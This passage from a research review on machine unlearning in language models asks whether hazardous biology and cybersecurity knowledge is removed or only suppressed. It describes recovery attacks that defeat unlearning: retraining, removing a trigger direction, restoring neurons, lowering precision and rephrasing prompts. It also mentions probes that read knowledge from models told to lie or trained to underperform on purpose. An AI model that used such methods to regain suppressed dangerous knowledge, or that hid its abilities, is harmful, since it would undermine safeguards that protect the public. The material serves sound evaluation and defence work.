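| The same fact, in Portuguese | 4% |
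| The library is quiet | −1% |

The Portuguese sentence means the same as the original but shares less of the weight change than a fact about salt does. The sentence about Spain states a different fact but shares most of the change. In this example, ranking the sentences by semantic distance gets their order mostly wrong. The sample is tiny, and a larger model may connect languages better, but the pattern agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that sentences of the same form bring back unlearned answers more readily than sentences on the same topic.

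Dahal and colleagues note that their inequality about nearby prompts holds for any change to the weights, not only unlearning. In this example, though, the facts are near each other because the model processes the questions in the same way, not necessarily because France and Spain have similar directions.

This seems to conflict with the biology results, where neighbouring concepts survived so well. Retain training may explain the difference. Processing the retain texts also involves the parts of a computation that many facts share, so training on those texts pushes the shared parts back towards their original state. Only the forget texts affect the parts specific to the target, so the lasting change is narrow. How far an erasure reaches would then depend on which shared parts the retain set repairs and on where the model represents the concepts.

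Unlearning may suppress a fact in two ways. It can damage processing that many facts share, which affects related facts too, but retraining on other facts can repair this damage. It can also remove what is specific to the fact, which lasts longer but doesn't affect related facts. Sondej and Yang found support for this in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. They divided each run at the point where the model's loss on retained texts had risen by 0.1%. Retraining reversed most of the unlearning that came after that point but not the unlearning that came before it. So if a model stops answering questions about a related hazardous concept because shared processing was damaged, retraining may restore that knowledge along with the benign knowledge.

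### Removing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes the shared part before calculating the weight change. It collects activations from the forget texts, takes their average m, and finds the perpendicular directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which they vary most. It treats these common directions as irrelevant to any particular fact and projects them out:

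a′ = a − (a·m̂)m̂

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′·pᵢ)pᵢ

where m̂ is m scaled to length 1. CIR removes 24 such directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, then calculates the weight change from what is left. In the example of France and Spain, removing s leaves f and e. They are perpendicular, so the change no longer affects Spain.

Unlike the projections in LEACE or INLP, this one is used only in calculating the update, so it removes no direction from the finished model's activations.

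For the main test, the researchers made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn selected WMDP facts, using three short sentences per question as the forget set. They stopped CIR when the model's error on ordinary text rose by 0.1%, but allowed a 3% rise for two older methods, which achieved almost nothing under the stricter limit. They then retrained each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity.

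Those ratios are large partly because the older methods achieved so little. With CIR and no retain training, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, well above guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from questions that are easy to guess. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other cybersecurity questions.

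Whether an erasure reaches other forms of the same question also depends on the training objective. When Sondej and Yang trained on the model's final outputs, the model stopped producing the hazardous answer but could still pick it from four options. Training on intermediate activations removed both abilities. A narrow erasure can therefore cover several ways of asking about one fact, provided it changes something the model uses to answer all of them.

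CIR's selectivity helps preserve benign neighbouring concepts, but it also spares hazardous ones that a cruder method might have removed by accident, so the developer has to target every fact that should be removed. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than they did, and that experts would have to write the unlearning texts and keep them secret.

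On biology, CIR took about 2.2 seconds per fact on one chip, so 100,000 facts would take about 62 hours if the time grew in proportion, which nobody has tested. Compiling the list of facts would take much longer, and the weak transfer to Russian and Portuguese suggests that the list would need entries in several languages.

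## Does a model that stops answering still hold the knowledge?

Retraining an unlearned model often brings back its answers, but it also changes the model, which always leaves some doubt about whether the knowledge was there beforehand. Several studies from 2026 avoid retraining and instead change how they score the model's answers, how they word the questions, or a few of the model's internal values while it runs.

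### Low scores, high probabilities

Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, November 2026). They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), researchers scored 23 unlearned models in two ways on the 1,987 questions. In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to 25%. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

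The two tests can disagree because the first also requires the model to match its most likely answer to a letter. Suppose a model gives the four answer texts probabilities of 0.004, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0005, making the first text at least four times as likely as any other. If unlearning has made the model output "C" whatever the question, it will still score about 25% on the first test.

"Most" is stronger evidence than it sounds. Zephyr and Llama 3 score roughly 45% on these questions before unlearning. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

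k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.45, and so k ≈ 0.27.

About two-fifths of the model's correct answers are therefore lucky guesses. On the questions it originally got right, a model that had kept all its knowledge but had to guess the lucky ones again would score about 69%, and a model that had lost everything would score 25%. A score above 50% is closer to full retention. But guesses are not purely random. Sondej and Yang found that the correct option was often the longest, so a model that favours long answers would keep some of its correct answers without knowing anything. Testing a model that had never learned the material would show how many it would get right this way.

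### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap describe one mechanism as similar to a "backdoor", which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here the trigger is the topic. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, the changes made by unlearning disrupt its later computation. A simple way to write this is

h′ = h + g(h)·s

where h is the original activations, s is a large shift, and g(h) is close to 1 on cybersecurity text and close to 0 on everything else. According to 凤凰网, the methods that look most successful on the usual test belong to this group.

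RMU trains the model to produce nearly this behaviour. Arditi and Chughtai had already examined an RMU model in 2024, and they explain in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that the method floods the activations with "junk" in hazardous contexts, and that removing the junk mostly made the model coherent again. Coherent text can still be wrong, so this alone doesn't show that the facts survived.

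The newer study has better evidence. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one overall direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction takes information out of the activations, and a single direction could not have supplied the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the answers must have come from the model's weights. Both methods started below 50%, so the models they produced are probably among the nine that seemed to have lost more. Comparing answer probabilities can therefore miss knowledge that a model still has.

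The researchers also returned a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This is weaker evidence, because the restored neurons come from the original model and may bring some of its knowledge with them. But only a few dozen were restored, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 凤凰网 gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The restored neurons therefore more likely gave access to answers stored elsewhere in the model than held the answers themselves.

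The second mechanism suppresses the answer near the output, after the answer seems to have formed about halfway through the layers. It appeared with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR. The neurons involved fire on all kinds of text, and unlearning made them 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. A neuron that normally lowers a word's score by 0.1 therefore lowers it by 5 when it is 50 times as active. Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so lowering the score by 5 divides the word's odds by about 150.

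Such neurons fire on every topic, so making them more active should also harm performance on topics far from the target. That may be part of why TAR and gradient difference lowered accuracy at every distance in Rinberg and colleagues' tests.

Trained refusal seems to be a less common reason that models stop answering. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a direction that controls refusal in models unlearned on biology with six methods. Only one model had a clear refusal direction, and removing it cut that model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%.

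*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why late suppression can leave knowledge in place. Let S be the sensitive fact, H the hidden activations and Y the output. The model computes Y from H, so

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; H).

The left side can fall to zero while the right side stays the same. The paper derives a separate bound for each side. The bound on the output can be very small if the last part of the model does not depend on S. The bound on the activations depends only on the earlier layers and stays above zero whatever the last part does. This fits gradient ascent and NPO models that suppress answers near the output. It applies less to RMU, which retrains some of the earlier layers.

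### Would an adjacent concept set off the trigger?

If a question about a hazardous adjacent concept doesn't set off the trigger, g(h) is zero and the model should answer as it did before unlearning. This is an inference from the mechanism, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. It assumes that the trigger explains the whole effect, but unlearning may also have changed other weights.

A trigger could also make the effect of distance more abrupt. Suppose it fires when the reading along some direction exceeds 4, and texts about the target give a reading of 10. An adjacent concept at a cosine of 0.5 would give a reading of 5 and be fully disrupted, while one at a cosine of 0.3 would give a reading of 3 and be unaffected. Projecting out the same direction would affect both, removing 25% of the first concept's squared length and 9% of the second's.

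Some indirect evidence suggests that these triggers are broad. *SHRED* found a distinctive word from the correct answer in the forget texts for fewer than half of the cybersecurity questions. A method that pushes accuracy across all the questions close to chance is therefore probably suppressing many facts it never trained on, as a trigger that responds to the general topic would. Shone and Dunlap also link the backdoor-like mechanism to unlearning that generalises. Such a trigger would probably cover a hazardous related concept that people write about in the same way as the target. It would also cover benign related concepts, which may be how RMU came to damage the model's knowledge of ordinary computer security.

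It is less clear whether the trigger covers hazardous concepts that appear in a different kind of text from the forget texts. In at least one model, features for code and features for prose form separate groups, so a trigger trained on articles about attacks might not fire on a program that carries one out. Because the trigger depends on context, the model could fail to produce a fact when a question reads like the forget texts but still produce it when the question is written differently.

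### One inhibitor for many facts

Layered Unlearning, a training method from 2025, is based on the hypothesis that ordinary unlearning builds one inhibitor, a shallow mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Disabling the inhibitor for some facts would then restore the others, which would explain why relearning one group of facts often brings back unrelated ones. A single direction or a few dozen neurons that suppress many answers would fit this hypothesis.

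Layered Unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors in the model. With two groups of facts, A and B, the developer first trains the model to unlearn A while retaining B, so the first inhibitor must not suppress B. The developer then trains it to unlearn both, which should add a second inhibitor for both groups. Retraining on B disables the second inhibitor, but the first still suppresses A. Retraining on A has to disable both inhibitors, so it also restores B. With k groups, the model unlearns the first i groups at stage i and retains the rest.

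The method made several unlearning techniques more resistant to relearning, as expected if the explanation is correct, though the extra rounds of training may also have contributed. Even then, adding inhibitors doesn't remove knowledge and only makes it harder to release all at once. It might also leave more gaps, because each early stage trains the model to retain some hazardous facts. That could make the inhibitors narrower and less likely to cover an adjacent concept that is in none of the groups.

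### Different questions about the same facts

All the interventions on neurons and directions require access to the model's internals. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 30 November 2026), a Microsoft Research study, changed only the questions and prompts. It tested six unlearning methods on facts about 200 fictional authors. The methods got near-perfect forgetting scores on standard tests, but revised questions and strategic prompts recovered much of the information. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests.

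The test is clean in one respect: because the authors are fictional, a model can't have learned the facts anywhere else. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are also easier to remove, so high recovery is more surprising here than it would be for virology. But 84.3% is a maximum, and a revised question may help with the answer. If a prompt leaves only two plausible answers, a model without the knowledge will be right half the time by guessing. Measuring how much of the recovery came from memory would require testing the same prompts on a model that had never been trained on facts about these authors.

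Some answers may return because the model can work them out from related knowledge that it still has. In their first study, Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to it. In an example from 凤凰网, the researchers intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. It still had enough related knowledge to narrow the answer down to the right region and profession.

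A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question about an erased fact by using related knowledge that remains. If that knowledge rules out two of the four options, the model will average 50% on such questions by guessing between the other two. The same could happen with an erased detail about a pathogen if the model still knows the pathogen's relatives, hosts and symptoms. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the fact survived. The distinction may not matter much for safety, because the user gets the answer either way.

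Removing the related knowledge as well would do more damage to harmless knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the word "John" both in answers about the author of the fourth Gospel and in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Disabling it everywhere would weaken both answers, even though the two subjects are unrelated.

### A small network with a known answer

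In a language model, nobody can list everything that a given activation contains. This is possible in Samanta and colleagues' small networks, which compress sixteen features x into h = Ex and reconstruct them as

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and features A and B point in opposite directions. The researchers trained each network to stop outputting B but kept E fixed, so the activations still carried exactly as much information about B.

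After this training, the output for B was close to zero and its AUROC averaged 0.505 across 100 networks, no better than guessing. Restoring a single number, B's entry in b, from a copy saved before the suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815.

For example, suppose that B at strength 1 adds 0.5 to its own score and that suppression has lowered the constant to −0.6. The score is then −0.1 when B is present and −0.6 when it is absent, and ReLU turns both into zero. Restoring only the constant, to −0.1, changes the scores to 0.4 and −0.1, so the output is positive only when B is present.

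A larger output alone does not show recovery. As a control, the researchers left the constant suppressed and replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which also made the output rise. In the same example, B now gives 0.1, but A lies in the opposite direction, so A alone scores −1.1 and gives 1.1. Across the 100 networks, the AUROC was 0.159, much worse than guessing. Anyone who tested only inputs that contained B would have mistaken the larger output for recovery. Similarly, a language model that starts naming pathogens again after an intervention has not recovered the knowledge unless it names the right ones.

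Even after the genuine recovery, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms. This is partly because A and B cancel each other on their shared axis. An input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3 produces the same value on that axis as one with A at 0.3 and no B, so no readout can always tell them apart.

The outcome also depended on the network's design. In a network with an extra trainable layer, restoring the constant raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. In one that used a smooth function instead of ReLU, suppression cut the typical size of the output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851. These tiny outputs still ranked the inputs almost as well as before. The 14 language models that still ranked the correct answer first behaved similarly.

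The last experiments let the compression itself change during suppression. Samanta and colleagues then tested the networks in several ways:

| Test for B | Before suppression | After suppression with trainable compression |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the constant restored | Not applicable | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision-tree probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Decision-tree probe with added noise | 0.915 | 0.502 |

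Decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, detected B even though the recovery attempt and the linear probe had both failed. Those two failures together therefore don't prove that a feature is absent. The signal the trees detected was faint, though, since noise equal to a tenth of the activations' typical size was enough to hide it.

B faded mainly because of the other features. In a separate run, the researchers trained only the fifteen other outputs, with no penalty on B's output at all. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the run with B always absent from the inputs, it stayed at exactly 0.2. B occurred independently of the other features, so it could only disturb their reconstruction. With the other features' readout held fixed, they show that the extra error is

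L(v) − L(0) = (σ²/n) · vᵀHv

v is B's direction, σ² is B's variance, n is the number of features, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. The error grows with the square of v's length, so training shrinks the parts of v that the other outputs respond to and leaves the rest.

This suggests that training on a retain set could gradually erase a target unrelated to the retained material. But knowledge of dangerous biology helps a model predict text about harmless biology, so the same training might preserve it. That fits what Li and colleagues saw when texts on biology restored what their model had just unlearned. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models follow the same dynamics.

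### What a probe can and can't show

The best evidence that some unlearning goes deeper than the output comes from Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. The method borrows from a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. For each question that a model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto takes the activations at the end of the correct option and subtracts the average of those at the end of the wrong ones. The average of these differences is a direction w. On a new question, each option gets the score

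r = x·w

where x is the activations at the end of that option, and the highest score marks the answer that the model recognises.

Dingeto first told eight models to answer falsely. The readout identified the correct answer with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer anyway. It also worked on models trained to underperform on purpose, although its accuracy on one model's hidden answers was only 0.63. After unlearning, accuracy fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer, most completely with RMU. When a model had unlearned only cybersecurity, its answers on biology and chemistry also became less clear to the readout, but were still readable.

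This seems to contradict the experiments in which RMU models regained most of their biology score after retraining on ten examples. Dingeto doesn't dispute those results, but counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and makes no claim about what retraining can do. Topic-triggered disruption would explain both findings. The readout detects a signal that the model produces while it processes the options. If the question itself disrupts the activations, that signal may never form, even though the weights still contain the fact. Running the same readout after removing the disruption would test this directly.

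A successful probe can mislead too. Dingeto trained an ordinary probe that scored 0.985, but it was detecting the answer the model was about to give. It fell to chance in a test where that answer differed from the one stored in the model. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In Samanta and colleagues' networks, decision trees could still detect B when the network's own output could not, even with its constant restored. Information that only a separately trained probe can extract is of little use to someone who wants a dangerous answer from the model.

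Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by changing its activations along that direction and checking whether the answer changes. When Dingeto added w to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of matched size. The model therefore uses the direction to some extent, though the added signal did not determine its answer in about four cases out of five. Recognising the right option among four is also easier than producing it unaided. The test works only on models that have not been trained to defeat it, because such training can hide the signal.

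### What suppression is still worth

Even if most unlearning only suppresses knowledge, it can still make that knowledge harder to get for users without access to the weights, because they can't remove a direction or restore neurons. In Che and colleagues' tests, attacks that changed only the input recovered much less from the RR and RMU models than attacks that changed the models themselves. Ronchetti's method barely changed what Qwen could recognise, but it stopped the model from complying with most hazardous requests.

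The protection depends on what an attacker can do. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that a good benchmark score shows suppressed behaviour under restricted conditions, but is little evidence of security against someone who can inspect the model or keep adapting the prompts. The survey recommends choosing a method according to who will have access. It says that if attackers may have the model itself, the aim should be actual forgetting, which no current method reliably provides. The Microsoft results suggest that the protection can fail even when attackers can only prompt the model.

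The amount of work also differs between attackers. Once someone has repaired a model with public weights, they can share the repaired version, so nobody else has to repeat the work. If a hazardous adjacent concept never sets off the trigger, even the first attacker wouldn't need to repair the model, because it would answer an ordinary question about that concept.

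## How to test whether an erasure is complete

A model may still answer ordinary questions about a related hazardous concept that the erasure missed, and an evaluator who tests only the target won't discover this. To tell whether the erasure is complete, the evaluator has to test each related hazardous concept as well as the target.

### Listing what should be gone

Evaluators should write down the scope of the erasure before anyone runs the unlearning method. Otherwise they can define the target as whatever the method removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that "forget harmful behaviour" leaves the boundary undefined. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making could mean only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well.

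Some questions involve both knowledge to be erased and knowledge to be kept, wherever the boundary is drawn. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient is a toxin that could be used as a weapon. The scope should state in advance whether the model should answer such questions.

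Working backwards from a harmful task is a better way to find the hazardous neighbours than measuring embedding distance, because two agents that could do the same harm may have separate literatures. The tester lists the task's stages, what someone would need to know at each, and what they could use instead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) organises its questions on biological threats this way, by five stages from ideation to release.

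A grid makes the gaps in such a list easy to see. In a test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan paired each of 82 named agents or methods with one of 16 kinds of step at which an attacker might be stuck. The test covers only a small share of the 1,312 possible pairs. It measures whether the model is willing to help, not what it knows, but the same grid would work for questions about knowledge.

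Each hazardous entry also needs benign ones beside it. *ConceptGuard* has 2,583 pairs of requests covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. Each pair contains a harmful and a benign request about the same concept, so an evaluator can check whether a model has lost the harmful use and kept the harmless one.

The first version of the list of concepts to test will probably have gaps. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) compares this problem to specifying rewards in reinforcement learning, where developers often have to revise the reward after an agent finds an unexpected way to exploit it. Evaluators can still fix the scope in advance if they number each version of the list. If they add a concept later, they need to run a new test, and the old result still applies only to the old list.

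### One score for each concept

Here is an invented example. A developer wants to remove ten hazardous concepts, and evaluators have 100 four-option questions on each. The model scores 75% on every concept before unlearning. Afterwards it scores 26% on nine of them and 70% on the tenth. The average is

(9 × 26 + 70) / 10 = 30.4%,

which looks close to the 25% expected from guessing. Measured by the average, unlearning has removed 89% of the model's margin over guessing. For the tenth concept it has removed only 10%.

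Scoring each concept separately takes many more questions than computing an average across concepts. On 100 questions, a model that only guesses will typically score within about 4.3 points of 25%, so a score of 70% clearly shows remaining knowledge, but 32% could be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a concept whose true score is 35%, and only a 0.5% chance of flagging a fully erased one, evaluators need about 230 questions on each concept. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions on 584 topics, or roughly two per topic, and a model that guesses would get both right one time in sixteen.

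The highest of many scores tends to be partly due to luck, so evaluators should retest the worst concepts on new questions and then report the worst result along with the average.

Results from another model can't replace this work. *ConceptGuard* scores each concept c by its separation,

Sep(c) = Help(c) − Harm(c),

where Help is how useful the model's answers to benign requests are and Harm is how harmful its answers to harmful requests are, both from 0 to 1. On a small Qwen model, requests about automation were among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four unlearning methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, they were among the three worst for all four. Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method.

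A report of Separation should include its two parts, Harm and Help, because a model that refuses everything and a model that helps with everything both have a Separation of zero. On the small Qwen model, gradient ascent reduced Harm to 0.07, the lowest of the four methods, but Help also fell to 0.08.

### Different wordings, forms and languages

Many methods train on questions in a particular form, and the effect may not extend to other questions about the same fact. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on claims from papers in OLMo's public training data. They wrote several questions about each claim, in formats such as multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets. Unlearning the first set of computer science questions with gradient difference lowered the share of exactly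 correct answers on that set from 94% to 58%. On the second set, which covered the same claims, the share fell only from 89% to 88%.

When the researchers unlearned the second set instead, accuracy fell by 6 points on that set and by 16 on the first. So forgetting can carry over to other questions, but how far depends on which questions the developer trained on, and an evaluator can't predict that from the score on the training set. In some experiments with Llama 3 on medical claims, accuracy on both sets fell by more than 40 points, but the model's MMLU score also fell, from 65% to 47%.

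The form of the test matters as much as the form of the training questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that results differed greatly between task formats for four methods on two models. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored the same recovery attempt on WMDP biology at 53.9% accuracy when the model chose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to produce the answer. By contrast, some of Shone and Dunlap's unlearned models did worse on letters than on answer texts. Evaluators need to use both forms because neither is reliably stricter.

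Feng and colleagues recommend a table that shows how much each model reveals in every format. Each format needs its own baseline. A score of 26% is about what guessing gives on questions with four options, but it could reflect a good deal of knowledge when the model writes its own answers.

Evaluators should also sample more than one answer to each question, because people can ask again. *Leak@k* measures how likely forgotten knowledge is to appear somewhere in k sampled answers, and found leaks on TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark. If a model reveals a fact in 2% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 100 answers reveals it is

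1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Counting an erasure as failed when any of 100 sampled answers is right exaggerates the danger if the user can't tell which answer is right. A model that never knew the fact will also sometimes guess it, so it should get the same number of attempts for comparison.

Tests should also cover several languages. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) included them among its eight kinds of test, and Sondej and Yang's example, in which one fact about France shared little between English and Portuguese, suggests why they matter. In *The Unlearning Mirage* (2026), Shah, Huang and colleagues report that asking about something under another name can also bring back a fact the model seemed to have forgotten. Organisms often have a common name, a scientific name and several strain names, and a question set should use all of them.

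### Questions that need several steps

A model can fail a direct question about a fact but still use the fact to answer another question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with six types of question, each with a different logical structure. A chain question, for instance, asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. The model must get from Louis Joseph to France and from France to Europe, and the question never mentions France. An elimination question rules out some candidates and leaves the right one. Another type works backwards from a false conclusion to a false premise.

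They measure forgetting by the share of the original accuracy that has gone:

FQ = 1 − Acc(unlearned) / Acc(original)

On Llama 3.1 8B, one method scored 59% on direct questions and 64% on chains, but only 28% on questions that work backwards. Two other methods had negative scores on some structures, meaning the model answered those questions better after unlearning than before. Earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions mostly used chains, so they would have missed this.

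Part of the difference may come from the questions. There are few continents to choose from, and a model might work out the answer to an elimination question from its wording without remembering anything. Like Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, the measure doesn't correct for guessing. Testing a model that had never learned the facts would show how much guessing and deduction contribute, but Qian and colleagues did not do this.

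### Recovery tests, with a control

Recovery tests should also give a result for each concept. In the invented example, evaluators could retrain the unlearned model on nine of the concepts, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every concept has had its turn. They would do the same with a model that never learned any of the ten. The results might look like this:

| Concept (invented figures) | After unlearning | After retraining on the other nine | Never-learned model after the same retraining |
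|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 1 to 8 | 26% | 36% | 35% |
| 9 | 26% | 64% | 35% |
| 10 | 70% | 73% | 35% |
| Average | 30.4% | 42.5% | 35% |

Concept 9 passed the first test but fails this one. Both models improved by about 10 points on the first eight concepts, presumably because retraining taught them something about the format or related facts. On concept 9, the unlearned model finished 29 points above the control, which new learning can't easily explain. The averages differ by only 7.5 points, so comparing only the averages would again miss the failure.

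Without the control, evaluators would have to guess how much the retraining taught. Deeb and Roger limit the problem by using independent facts, but facts that look independent may still be related. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, even though it had seen nothing about them. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model guess.

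A specially optimised prompt can also carry information into a model. Feng and colleagues calculate that the 100-token prompts in Łucki and colleagues' work could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to specify 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prompts on fewer than ten questions, so the prompts can't simply have listed the answers to the rest. But the calculation supports Feng and colleagues' recommendation that evaluators set and publish a limit on how much information a test may add.

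Some recovery tests give the model almost no new information. Qian and colleagues sampled more answers, repeated important words from the question, and stored the weights at lower precision. Lower precision brought back 86% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed in Llama 3.1 8B. Rounding the weights can't add facts to a model, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. One erasure method, PALU, kept recovery on Llama below 13% in all three tests, but it halved the model's score on a reasoning test.

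A model that never learned the concept is the hardest part of the test to obtain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls retraining from scratch computationally infeasible for modern language models, and Hu, Kale and colleagues add that evaluators may not have the original training data. Retraining is feasible for smaller models, though, since O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. A developer could test an unlearning method on two models of that size, one trained with the concept and one without, before using it on a larger model, but the result might not carry over.

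A control needs less compute when the material is new to the model. *ConceptGuard* first trains a model on harmful and benign examples, then has it unlearn the harmful ones. The control is a copy of the original model trained only on the benign examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control had a separation of 0.62, while the best unlearning method reached 0.31. This comparison of methods is useful, but, as with TOFU, newly taught material may be easier to remove.

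### Looking for benign losses

A model could pass all the tests described so far by losing most of biology, so evaluators have to test the benign half of the list just as carefully. They can also search for losses that nobody thought to list. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used two methods to search for such losses, which they call knowledge holes. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question, not covered by the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

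One test uses harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. After RMU, a Zephyr model gave answers of the lowest quality to 45.7% of these questions, compared with none before. For example, it could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to other sciences. Its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point.

The researchers then trained a second model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The failure rate was 98.7%, but they had kept only the questions that produced the worst answers during the search. This rate shows that such questions are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's harmless knowledge is gone. The 45.7% figure is a better guide to that, but only for knowledge close to the forget set.

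In an experiment with a different method and forget set, Ko and colleagues tried to repair the holes by retraining the unlearned model on the questions they had found. One version of the retraining restored the answers to the keyword questions almost completely, but it raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to 90%. When they instead added the questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, harmful responses stayed at zero but new holes appeared. Any repair therefore requires rerunning the whole test with new benign questions.

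Hu, Kale and colleagues test models on prompts that mix hazardous and harmless material. In one test, they replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set, so a question about abstract algebra might include the name of a viral protein among its options. The correct answers stayed the same, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. Accuracy hardly changed with the other methods they tested. RMU's drop fits the idea that hazardous vocabulary triggers a general disruption.

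Another test put a hazardous question and a harmless one in the same prompt. The answers to the harmless question overlapped much less with the original model's. For gradient ascent on WMDP, the overlap score fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Some of that drop may come from having to answer two questions at once, and the published comparison doesn't show how much the original model's answers changed with the paired prompt.

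No existing benchmark supplies the whole test:

| Benchmark | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *ConceptGuard* | Harmful and benign uses of the same concept, scores per concept, a never-learned control on two models | The most dangerous subjects, recovery tests |
| Ko and colleagues | A search for lost benign knowledge near to and far from the target | A search for hazardous concepts that survived |
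| Qian and colleagues | Six kinds of multi-step question, three recovery tests | Hazardous knowledge, other languages, a never-learned control |
| *BLUR* | Prompts that mix hazardous and harmless material, retraining texts at three degrees of relatedness | Scores per concept, a never-learned control |

*ConceptGuard* excludes concepts with no benign use, such as bioterrorism. Its harmful examples come from an older model than its benign ones, so a model might separate the two partly by style.

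### Rebuilding what the list removed

Barez and colleagues object that a model could lose every concept on the hazard list and still be able to do the dangerous thing. They distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which comes from many pieces of knowledge working together. A model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis might find another route from ordinary chemistry, and one that has lost a software exploit might rebuild it from basic programming.

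Adding more concepts to the list would not solve this. A thousand harmless facts form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three, and nobody can check which of these combinations are dangerous. Removing the harmless facts would erase knowledge the developer wants to keep.

Barez and colleagues argue for this possibility more than they demonstrate it, and how often it happens will depend on how well the model reasons. The experiments with multi-step questions offer some support. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) says they show that models can often reconstruct a removed fact by another chain of reasoning. A fact about someone's citizenship is much easier to reconstruct than a laboratory method, but stronger models can presumably reconstruct more.

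The objection also applies to a model that never learned the hazardous material, because it has the same harmless knowledge to work from. If an unlearned model can rebuild an ability no better than this control can, the erasure is complete by the standard of the third view, though the model may still be dangerous. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating complete erasure as proof of safety than against the possibility of complete erasure.

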